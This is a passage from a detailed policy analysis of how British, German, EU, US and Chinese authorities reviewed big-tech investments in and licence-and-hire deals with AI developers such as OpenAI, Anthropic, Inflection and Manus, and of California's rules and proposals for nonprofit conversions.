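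The CMA gave particular weight to the new computing terms, which Microsoft had announced six weeks earlier. The decision might have been closer a year before. The investigation may have encouraged Microsoft to reduce its influence over OpenAI, but OpenAI's growing need for computing power gave both companies a reason to change the contract anyway.

The CMA's formal inquiry lasted one day, after nearly 15 months of preliminary work, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Critics quoted in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* suspected that government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth had affected the outcome. That is possible, but German and EU officials had already declined to treat the partnership as a merger.

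The CMA had passed up two earlier chances to investigate. In 2019 it saw no reason to, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new $10 billion investment. Officials again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new contract did not change that. By then, the deadline for investigating the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had passed.

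### The German and EU reviews

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, faced almost the same problem. Its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* dates Microsoft's material influence to 2019, or 2021 at the latest. This influence was enough of a link under German law, but OpenAI did not have substantial activities in Germany until 2023. A stronger link could have required a new notification, but officials concluded that the 2023 investment had not strengthened it.

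The German authority published its position on 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and promised to look again if Microsoft's influence grew. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 argued in its *EU submission to European Commission on Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that the leadership struggle that followed and other developments strongly suggested that Microsoft had "decisive influence", the EU's legal test for control.

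The European Commission disagreed. *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) reported in April that the Commission would not open a formal investigation because Microsoft did not direct OpenAI. In June the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, confirmed in a speech that Microsoft had not gained lasting control but added that "the story is not over" (The Decoder, *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*). She warned that partnerships must not become "a disguise" for controlling influence (AP).

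Her officials then asked Microsoft's rivals whether its exclusivity clauses with OpenAI harmed competition, according to Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024). They could do this because competition law also restricts harmful agreements between separate companies, even when merger control doesn't apply. The Bundeskartellamt likewise said that because it did not treat Microsoft and OpenAI as affiliated, their cooperation had to follow the ordinary rules of competition law.

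### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA closed its cases on Anthropic's two largest partnerships in autumn 2024, for different reasons. They look similar on paper, and both gave Anthropic much more freedom than OpenAI had:

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of investment | Capped-profit interests | Notes convertible into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares and convertible notes |
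| Computing supply | Exclusive until January 2025 | Main supplier, not exclusive | Another supplier, not exclusive |
| Right to be consulted on major business issues | Not published | Yes | Yes |
| Material influence | Yes, since 2019 | Not decided | No |
| Why the CMA stopped | No rise to de facto control | Size tests not met | No material influence |

By March 2024 Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Amazon's chips and offer its models through Amazon's cloud. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepted that such supply contracts and consultation rights could contribute to material influence. The CMA did not have to decide whether they did in this case, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and it found no product of which the two companies together supplied at least 25%.

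The result of the share test depends heavily on how officials define the product. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, argued that Amazon and Anthropic overlapped only in developing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. It said the CMA had counted over 300 competitors in that field. Each company's share could be very different if officials counted only the most capable models. The CMA tried several definitions and measures in Amazon's case but did not publish them.

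Anthropic would probably meet the turnover test now. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so it would exceed the UK threshold, which rose to £100 million in January 2025, if half of one per cent of that revenue came from the UK. A further test introduced at the same time applies when a company with UK turnover above £350 million and at least a third of some UK market buys into a business with UK links. Amazon might meet this test however small the business it bought into. But if Amazon already had material influence over Anthropic in 2024, the CMA can no longer review how Amazon acquired it.

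The deciding question in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) was whether Google had influence over Anthropic. The CMA found that Google had no votes and no right to a board seat. Google had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar ones, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic got most of its computing power from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. Internal documents showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, but it was mostly technical. The CMA also asked about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic replied that, as far as it knew, no trustee worked or had worked at Google.

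This reasoning is persuasive for 2024, but it relies on Anthropic being able to play its suppliers off against one another. Anthropic has since committed to far larger computing contracts, and some of Google's funding now depends on revenue targets. According to Weil, the CMA's approach implies that an exclusive supply contract could be enough for material influence if it locks a developer in. Several very large non-exclusive contracts might also restrict a developer, but no single supplier would have that influence.

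The Google case also shows how late an authority can learn the terms of a deal. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic first signed a private letter setting out Google's extra rights. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while it was asking about Amazon.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to provide documents and answer questions about their business and their relations with other companies. The agency can do this without suspecting them of breaking the law or first deciding whether anyone has gained control. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic, and they supplied information until September.

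The FTC's staff published their findings in January 2025. Using public reports, they put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. The developers had promised to spend much of this money on the investors' own cloud services. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, which had reportedly invested less than that. One cloud company noted in its files that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

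The staff also found contract rights that would not show up in a list of shareholders:

- At least one developer could not release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends.
- One planned to use its partner's model outputs to train its own competing models.
- At least one partnership let the companies place engineers inside each other's teams.

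These terms matter for AI companies' independence because a supplier that knows a developer's plans, finances and methods can pressure it even if the supplier has no voting rights. But the staff removed identifying details, so readers usually can't tell whose contract contained which term. Anthropic's trustees and the attorneys general supervising OpenAI would have to get that information from the companies.

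The study was not binding, and the staff made no finding on whether any partnership was illegal. They identified three possible problems: rivals might lose access to chips and skilled workers, developers might find it hard to change suppliers, and cloud companies might misuse sensitive information. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, was less cautious and said in the announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

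Two Republican commissioners supported publishing the facts but objected to the list of possible problems. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) told readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions. He also wrote that the FTC must make sure large technology companies do not control AI innovators to protect themselves from competition. Ferguson became the FTC's chair three days later, so the criticism did not mean the agency would lose interest in the subject.

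### What the authorities did next

No government merger case against any of the three partnerships had become public by early December 2026. In Europe, the authorities' main later steps concerned cloud computing as a whole. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) notes that the CMA was still investigating Microsoft's cloud business when it closed the OpenAI case. In July 2025 the group running that investigation recommended that the CMA consider Microsoft and Amazon for special rules for the most powerful digital companies.

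The European Commission promised to keep monitoring AI markets when its staff published a policy paper on generative AI in 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes policy brief competition generative AI and virtual worlds*). In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on dominant digital platforms. Rules of this kind could make it easier for AI developers to change suppliers, but would not give anyone a say over who owns a developer.

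### How Microsoft's rights changed in 2025

Microsoft's position at OpenAI had meanwhile changed again in the October 2025 recapitalisation. Its stake fell to about 27% of OpenAI Group. OpenAI put the previous stake at 32.5%, excluding its recent funding rounds. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity. Under the UK test, both changes reduced Microsoft's influence.

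The deal gave Microsoft less power over where OpenAI bought computing but stronger rights to the technology. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence until AGI and would still have access to OpenAI's models afterwards, until 2032. Lockwood explains in notes on the deal that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. The nonprofit's board could no longer keep AGI from Microsoft by declaring that OpenAI had built it.

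Microsoft could bargain for these terms because OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure. In October 2024, OpenAI had warned the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA treated this as a further sign of high influence, but not of control. A year later, Microsoft got better technology rights in the same negotiation that reduced its stake. The new contract would have been open to CMA review only if it gave Microsoft the power to determine OpenAI's policy, and nothing in the published terms suggests that it did.

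### Did merger control miss the problem?

Critics of the partnerships have a good case on timing. British and German officials both believed that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft used this influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims, but neither authority decided whether that harmed competition. The CMA warned that closing the case did not mean there were "no competition concerns". National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* repeats this warning and reports criticism of the decision from the campaign group Foxglove.

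Microsoft, however, told Stolton that its partnership with OpenAI had created competition, and Amazon said in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* that its investment in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition". These claims are plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic needed enormous amounts of computing power before they had much revenue, and cloud companies were by far their largest source of computing power. The two developers now compete directly with Google's models.

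However, the FTC's documents suggest that the partnerships also had drawbacks. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for their own models as well as their partner's, so that partnership may have removed one competing developer while creating another. In 2023 one cloud company also wrote that it could not supply a growing number of start-ups with the chips they needed. No authority compared the market with how it would probably have developed without the deals, which is necessary to weigh these effects. The companies' claim that the partnerships helped competition and the critics' claim that they harmed it therefore both remain untested.

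Merger control offers less protection for OpenAI's mission than critics concerned mainly with that mission expect. Even a full inquiry would have examined the effects on customers and rivals, not whether Microsoft's money was drawing a charity away from its purpose. Ministers have separate powers to intervene on national security and a few other public-interest grounds. The usual remedies might not have made AI safer either. An order to give Microsoft's rivals access to OpenAI's models would have helped competition by spreading the technology more widely, which some people worried about AI would oppose.

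The gap in timing would be easier to close. The four months could start when a target first becomes large enough to review, if that happens after the deal. The CMA could then probably have examined Microsoft's material influence, without having to prove control, in 2023 or 2024, when OpenAI's sales were growing fast. Investors in small companies would dislike the rule, because an authority could reopen a deal years later, when the investment had succeeded.

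## Deals that hire the staff and license the technology

A large company can get most of what makes an AI start-up valuable by hiring its staff and licensing its technology, without buying any shares in it. Microsoft made an early and unusually well-documented deal of this kind with Inflection AI in March 2024. Competition authorities in Britain, Germany and the EU all thought the deal amounted to a merger, but only the British authority had the power to review it, and it allowed the deal to stand.

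### What Microsoft took from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. The company, a PBC, trained its own models and ran Pi, a chatbot designed to be a sympathetic companion. In *An Inflection point*, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) said its purpose was to use AI to improve "human well-being and productivity" while working for the common good, and called the PBC form "a modest step in the right direction". In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, at a valuation of $4 billion.

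On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, and most of Inflection's 70 employees joined them. Microsoft did not want people to see this as an acquisition, according to Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes, in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*. But the contracts described in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) went well beyond ordinary recruitment:

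- Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to all of Inflection's intellectual property for developing models and chatbots.
- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and relaxed the limits on how Inflection could spend it.
- Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection some of the engineers it had just hired, so that they could help their replacements.

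The CMA removed the prices from its published decision. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) put them at $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver of claims. The total was about a sixth of Inflection's valuation nine months earlier.

Inflection used the licence fee to repay investors, as Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. According to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*, investors in the first major round were to get 1.5 times their money and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times, and both groups kept their shares. Repaying the full $1.3 billion at that rate would take $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Part of that round was cloud credit instead of cash, so the promised return probably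 applied to a smaller sum. Inflection may also have had some of the money left.

The remaining company kept its technology, appointed Sean White as chief executive, and turned to selling AI to businesses. It tried to get rid of computing capacity it no longer needed and, that August, limited free use of Pi. Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had told Hu and Varghese that the company would be "a shell of its former self". In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) launched new features for Pi and still described itself as a PBC. The announcement refers to "custom fine-tuned models" but mentions no new foundation model, so Inflection may no longer be trying to compete with the leading developers.

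### Four authorities on the same facts

| Authority | Did it see a merger? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK (CMA) | Yes | Cleared in September 2024 |
| European Commission | Yes | Lost its route to a review in September 2024 |
| Germany (Bundeskartellamt) | Yes | Too little business in Germany to review |
| US (FTC) | No public finding | Press reported an inquiry in June 2024 |

Microsoft told the CMA that it had not acquired a business. It said that each employee had chosen to resign, that the deal did not depend on how many accepted job offers, and that some had stayed or gone elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It called the hiring "an important aspect of a free and competitive labour market".

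The CMA applied a test from a 2015 Supreme Court case about the ferry company SeaFrance, which is whether the buyer got more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the open market. The CMA decided that Microsoft had, because it acquired a team with established projects and shared ways of working that could carry on Inflection's plans for consumer AI inside Microsoft straight away. The CMA added that the core team and its know-how would have counted as a business even without the licence. Buyers in later deals therefore can't escape British merger control just by taking a narrower licence.

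The deal also had to meet a size test. The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites, with Inflection contributing no more than five percentage points. Microsoft's share included visits to ChatGPT, which the CMA counted because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's own chatbot would probably not have reached 25%, so the CMA could probably review the Inflection deal only because Microsoft had earlier invested in OpenAI.

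On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal. It found that Pi had a very small share of UK visits and had not sustained its user growth. Competitors didn't see Pi's emotional style as a threat and could copy it if customers came to value it. Few people would dispute the CMA's finding on the evidence it describes, but the finding concerns only competition.

The European Commission (2024) also thought the deal was a merger, because it transferred Inflection's position in the markets for models and chatbots to Microsoft. But the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. The Commission therefore relied on Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask it to examine a deal below those thresholds. Seven member states did so at the Commission's invitation.

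### The Illumina judgment

The Commission had used Article 22 in the same way against Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines. Illumina bought Grail, a company developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so no member state could review the purchase under its own law. The Commission encouraged national authorities to refer the deal anyway and later prohibited it.

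On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state can't refer a deal to the European Commission if the state has no power to review it. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports that the judges also barred the Commission from encouraging such referrals. Critics had called the practice overreach, while the Commission had defended it as a way to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up to shut it down.

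The ruling came 16 days before the Commission's deadline to decide whether to accept the Inflection case. All seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission made no decision. The judges had not considered whether hiring a company's staff can be a merger, so the ruling did not affect the Commission's view on that point.

Germany then considered the deal under its own merger law, which includes a test based on price. This test is useful for deals involving start-ups that have raised a lot of money but have few sales. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the deal as a "de facto takeover" worth more than €400 million, enough to meet the price test. But Pi had few users in Germany, so Inflection, like OpenAI before 2023, did too little business there for merger control to apply. The authority closed the case in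 November 2024.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid having to notify regulators. A year later, the agency had brought no case over it. The price was more than five times $119.5 million, the threshold above which US companies normally had to notify deals in 2024. But the notification rules cover purchases of voting shares and assets. Employees are not assets, and officials have generally not treated a non-exclusive licence as an asset purchase, because the original owner can still use the technology and license it to others.

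### The deals that followed

Other large technology companies made similar deals over the next two years. The prices below are press figures, since the companies mostly did not publish their terms:

| Deal | Date | Reported price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | Licence, founders and many of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Licence, both founders and some researchers |
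| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | About $14.3 billion | 49% non-voting stake, chief executive and some staff |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Licence, chief executive and some researchers |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | About $20 billion | Licence, founder and senior staff |

According to press reports, the FTC asked Amazon about the Adept deal in 2024, and the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. Neither inquiry led to a public case within a year of the deal.

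Unlike the other deals, Meta's included a large stake, but in non-voting shares, which are mostly exempt from the notification rules. Nvidia reportedly paid about thirty times what Microsoft had paid Inflection, so licence-and-hire deals are no longer only low-priced exits for struggling start-ups.

### Paying investors and letting people move

People who defend these deals can point to Inflection. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company had not found an effective business model, and the CMA thought it would have faced "significant challenges" in winning customers from its competitors. Without Microsoft's money, investors might have lost much of their investment and the staff might have left anyway. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn, in a post quoted by Om.co (2024), that all of Inflection's investors would have "a good outcome".

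Employees should also be free to change jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. This helps new companies as well as large ones, because researchers can leave a large laboratory to start their own companies.

Employees could change jobs without the licence and payments that these deals include. An employer that recruits people one at a time doesn't usually pay their old company $30 million to give up its legal claims, or supply the money to repay its investors. Officials could review those arrangements without telling any engineer where to work. They would have to do it early, because no court would order hundreds of people back to their old employer. After the staff had moved, an authority could perhaps cancel the licence, but this might leave the start-up with neither its team nor the buyer's money.

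Staff do not always fare well in these deals. When Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and a small group of researchers, most of the employees stayed behind. Three days later another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company and promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds. In an ordinary takeover the buyer pays every shareholder, but in a licence-and-hire deal the money goes to the start-up, whose board has more freedom to decide who benefits.

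The term "killer acquisition" doesn't fit most of these deals well. *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ "Killer Acquisition" Scrutiny?* (Hoppe, 2026) describes such acquisitions as designed to neutralise a start-up rather than to use its technology or people. Microsoft, by contrast, wanted Inflection's team to work on its own chatbot, Copilot. The concern with these deals is that independent developers disappear into a few large companies, which can happen even when the buyer makes good use of everyone it hires.

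### What happens to the public purpose

Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and the duties of such a company bind its own directors. When Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft, an ordinary company, those duties did not move with them. Inflection kept its legal purpose but lost most of the people who could have pursued it with a leading model.

A full takeover would have involved more formal steps. In Delaware, shareholders vote on a merger or a sale of substantially all of a company's assets. Directors who grant a non-exclusive licence can argue that they have sold nothing, because the company still owns its technology. Inflection's shareholders had some say because they had to agree to the waiver, but they also stood to be repaid.

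Inflection's 2023 statement closely follows the wording of Delaware's PBC statute. If Inflection is a Delaware company, only holders of at least 2% of its shares could have brought a balancing claim, and most of them were probably investors who had just got their money back. Delaware's lenient test protects only directors who have no conflict of interest, and Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and Inflection. That would have given a plaintiff one useful argument, but nobody appears to have tried it.

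Inflection was also one of seven AI companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, including to test their models before release. Microsoft made the same commitments, so the staff moved from one signatory to another. If they had joined a company that had made no such commitments, Inflection's would not have covered their new employer, and a promise to test powerful new models has little effect at a company that no longer builds them.

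The agreements that now protect OpenAI's mission have a similar gap. If a competitor hired most of OpenAI's researchers and took a non-exclusive licence, control of OpenAI Group would not formally change, so the nonprofit might not have to give California its 21 days' notice. A similar deal was possible in November 2023, when Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's trust might at least get advance notice if a capable model were transferred, but it couldn't stop the staff from leaving.

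### Would the new rules catch these deals?

In February 2025, the United States introduced a longer notification form that required more documents about each deal. The form did not change which deals companies had to report, so it would not have made Microsoft report the Inflection deal. Hoppe writes that the FTC and the Justice Department now look more closely at technology companies' purchases of AI start-ups below the reporting thresholds. This may help, but the agencies still have to find out about each of these deals from the press or a complaint.

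The European Commission began revising its merger guidelines in May 2025. The guidelines explain how officials judge a deal's effects on competition once they have the power to review it. Better guidance on start-ups and innovation could therefore change the result of a review, but it would not have restored the Commission's ability to review the Inflection deal.

National "call-in" powers let an authority demand a review of a deal below the usual thresholds if it might harm competition. A country with such a power can review the deal itself, so under the Illumina judgment it can also refer the deal to the Commission. Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in 2024. The Commission cleared the purchase, but Nvidia contested the referral in court. The Dutch authority, ACM, asked for a new power over smaller deals when it withdrew its referral request in the Inflection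 case. Companies dislike call-in powers because they can't be sure in advance whether a small deal is safe from review.

Andreas Mundt, the president of the Bundeskartellamt, prefers tests based on a deal's price. According to the law firm Noerr, Germany and Austria had used such tests in about 130 cases, mostly in technology and pharmaceuticals. Mundt proposed lowering the German threshold from €400 million to €300 million and counting a target's possible future business in Germany. The Inflection deal already met the €400 million threshold, so lowering it would have made no difference. Counting future business might have made a difference, because a chatbot with few German users can quickly gain more.

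In Britain, the test added in January 2025 already makes such deals easier to review, because it doesn't require the two companies to compete with each other. The CMA could probably use it to review another deal like Microsoft's without counting ChatGPT.

### How China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus

China has shown that a government can go much further when it relies on national security instead of competition law. On 29 December 2025 Manus, a start-up that makes a general-purpose AI agent, announced that it was joining Meta. Meta was buying the company outright rather than making a licence-and-hire deal, and press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Manus was based in Singapore, but engineers at a Beijing company had developed the early version of its agent, and it had moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff abroad only that year.

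China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules including those on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, announced in a single sentence that the state's investment security office had prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to revoke it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The office gave no reasons. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

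The office acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since 2021. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* says that China had never publicly used this mechanism before. Applying it was difficult because an American company had bought a Singaporean one. In a paper published by Chambers, a Chinese disputes lawyer argues that the office solved this problem by treating Manus as a continuous "project" that had begun in China, whichever company now owned it. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly", and the office can order the parties to restore the situation that existed before the deal. The lawyer found no public evidence that officials applied the export or data rules.

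Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, suggests in *The Meta-Manus deal* that officials feared losing technology, data and skilled people to an American competitor, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese rules. This is plausible, but Zhou inferred it from an order that gave no reasons.

The parties unwound the deal. In June the early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus told its users that it had to delete some of the data they had created since the deal was announced. They had 12 days to download it, according to Stanciuc's calculation in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the founders were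 running Manus independently again by early September. Nobody outside the two companies can tell what Meta's engineers had learned by then.

The Chinese rules could probably cover a licence-and-hire deal too. Zhou explains that the rules define control to include the ability to materially influence a company's staff or technology, even without a majority of its shares. That describes what Microsoft gained from Inflection better than anything in the US notification rules does. But the rules are meant to protect national security as the state sees it, and officials could just as easily use them to stop a more careful owner from acquiring a start-up. The parties can't appeal against the decision in court or within the government.

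## California's proposals for reviewing conversions, and the hospital precedent

California's attorney general can block a charity's sale of a hospital, but he has no such power when a charity transfers an AI laboratory to a company. In 2025 and 2026 a state legislator and two campaigners made proposals to give the state more control over such conversions, but none became law.

### Notice and consent

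Most California charities only have to give the attorney general 20 days' notice before transferring substantially all their assets, and he can waive the requirement, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5913*. If he objects to the deal, he has only those 20 days to talk the charity out of it or persuade a judge to stop it.

Hospitals face a stricter rule, which the legislature added in 1996. Under section 5914 of the California Corporations Code, a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility needs the attorney general's written consent as well. He has 90 days to consent, refuse, or consent with conditions, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 5915*. He must also hold a public meeting, and an independent expert usually studies how the sale would affect local health care. Counsel Stack's *California § 5917* (2026) lists factors such as fair market value and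 the effect on the community's health care, but he can weigh any factor he considers relevant.

If the attorney general does nothing, an ordinary charity can close its sale when the 20 days are up, but a hospital can't close without his answer.

The two rules also treat charities from other states differently. Section 5914(d), reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, extends the consent rule to "any foreign nonprofit corporation" (one formed outside California) that runs a health facility. *Attorney General Regulations Under Nonprofit Corporation Law*, from the California Attorney General's Office, limits this to facilities in California. The notice rule has no equivalent sentence, and a judge could well read the omission as deliberate. So a Delaware charity needs consent to sell a hospital in Los Angeles, but OpenAI's nonprofit may not even have had to give notice in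 2019.

### Blue Cross of California

The best-known Californian conversion was that of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public in 1993. Blue Cross kept the other shares and remained a nonprofit, so its managers argued that it had not converted and owed nothing to charity. OpenAI adopted much the same structure in 2019.

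California's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, had let the restructuring go ahead. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the department's commissioner, Gary Mendoza, concluded that Blue Cross still owed a debt to the public. Blue Cross offered about $100 million, but when it completed its conversion in 1996, it gave about $3.2 billion in cash and WellPoint shares to two new foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. The HealthCare Foundation sold the shares over time and passed 80% of the proceeds to the Endowment.

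The final sum was about 32 times the earlier offer. Regulators weren't responsible for the whole increase, because Blue Cross made the earlier offer when it still planned to remain a nonprofit and would have owed less as one. But Blue Cross would have had little reason to pay more if it hadn't needed a regulator's approval.

Two features of the settlement matter for AI. WellPoint's shares already traded on a stock exchange, so officials could use the market price to value them. The foundations received money to spend on Californians' health but no lasting say in how WellPoint treated its customers.

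### A refusal in Maryland

WellPoint later tried to buy CareFirst, a nonprofit Blue Cross insurer based in Maryland, for about $1.37 billion. The deal required CareFirst to become a for-profit company first. In March 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal, and CareFirst remained a nonprofit. Larsen found that the price was too low, that the directors had neglected the company's nonprofit mission, and that its executives had negotiated large bonuses for themselves.

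CareFirst had to persuade Larsen that the deal served the public, and he could stop it without first proving in court that it was unlawful. By contrast, an attorney general who objects to an AI charity's plans has to make the case against them.

### What happened after conversions

Researchers have mostly studied the effects of conversions rather than whether reviews work. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with 631 that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, but the researchers found no difference in death rates or in the share of poor patients treated. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, found that conversions of Blue Cross insurers did not raise premiums on average, but that premiums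 rose by about 13% where the converting insurer had a large market share.

These results are mildly reassuring about hospitals, but they don't show that state reviews were the reason, since neither study set out to compare closely reviewed conversions with other conversions. The evidence that reviews secure fair value comes mainly from individual cases such as Blue Cross. Dafny's result suggests that officials should worry most about a conversion when customers have few alternatives.

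### Assembly Bill 501

Diane Papan, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, proposed an outright ban instead of a review. She used Assembly Bill 501, which she had introduced in February 2025 on a different subject. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) noted that the new text never mentioned OpenAI. It applied to any "startup venture capital nonprofit", which CalMatters' *AB 501* shows meant a charity that met at least three of these conditions within ten years:

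- It had revenue of at least $100 million over five years.
- It owned or controlled a for-profit company that had raised more than $1 billion from outsiders, or in which another company had a stake.
- Its current or former directors, officers or employees had a stake in that company, or a promise of one.
- Most of its directors left within 12 months.
- It paid its leaders more than $5 million in a year.
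- Pay made up more than 75% of its spending in a year.

OpenAI met at least four of the criteria, and few other charities could have met three. It had received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, Microsoft had invested billions in its for-profit arm, its employees shared in that arm's profits, and five of its six directors left the board in November 2023.

The bill would have barred such a charity from becoming a for-profit company or transferring more than $100 million of assets to one. It would have counted licensing as a transfer and know-how as an asset. It would also have added together all transfers to the same buyer over 60 months, so a charity could not avoid the limit by selling in small pieces. The attorney general would have had to enforce the ban and could not have approved an exception, even for a deal at a fair price.

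This would probably have covered the recapitalisation OpenAI completed in October 2025. Although the nonprofit did not become a company, it exchanged its claim on profits above the cap, worth far more than $100 million, for shares. However, Papan's text had no urgency clause, and ordinary California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year. Even if the legislature had passed the ban in 2025, OpenAI could still have closed its deal two months before the ban began.

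The ban lasted ten days. CalMatters' record of the bill shows how often its subject changed:

| Date | Subject of the bill |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | How many people must sign a new nonprofit's founding articles |
| 24 March 2025 | Ban on conversions and large transfers |
| 3 April 2025 | Public notice before the sale of an aircraft over an unpaid bill |
| 5 January 2026 | False claims against other people's property |

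Papan replaced the ban "without announcement", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). No committee had heard or voted on it. Marcus reported in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit* that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had signed a petition supporting the ban. Marcus, who also signed it, repeated a rumour that Altman had telephoned Papan just before the change, but he offered no evidence.

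With the ban gone, supporters of intervention turned to the attorney general, Rob Bonta. More than fifty organisations signed the April petition to him, which put OpenAI's charitable assets at up to $300 billion, according to Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). Assembly Bill 501 passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 78–0 and became law in September 2026, but by then it dealt only with false liens, which are fraudulent claims that someone owes a debt secured on their property.

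### The ballot measure to supervise OpenAI

Californians can also make law by popular vote if enough of them sign a petition. On 1 December 2025, five weeks after OpenAI's recapitalisation, Poornima Ramarao filed a ballot measure to reopen it. Her son, Suchir Balaji, was a former OpenAI researcher who publicly criticised the company before he died in 2024. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity sponsored the campaign.

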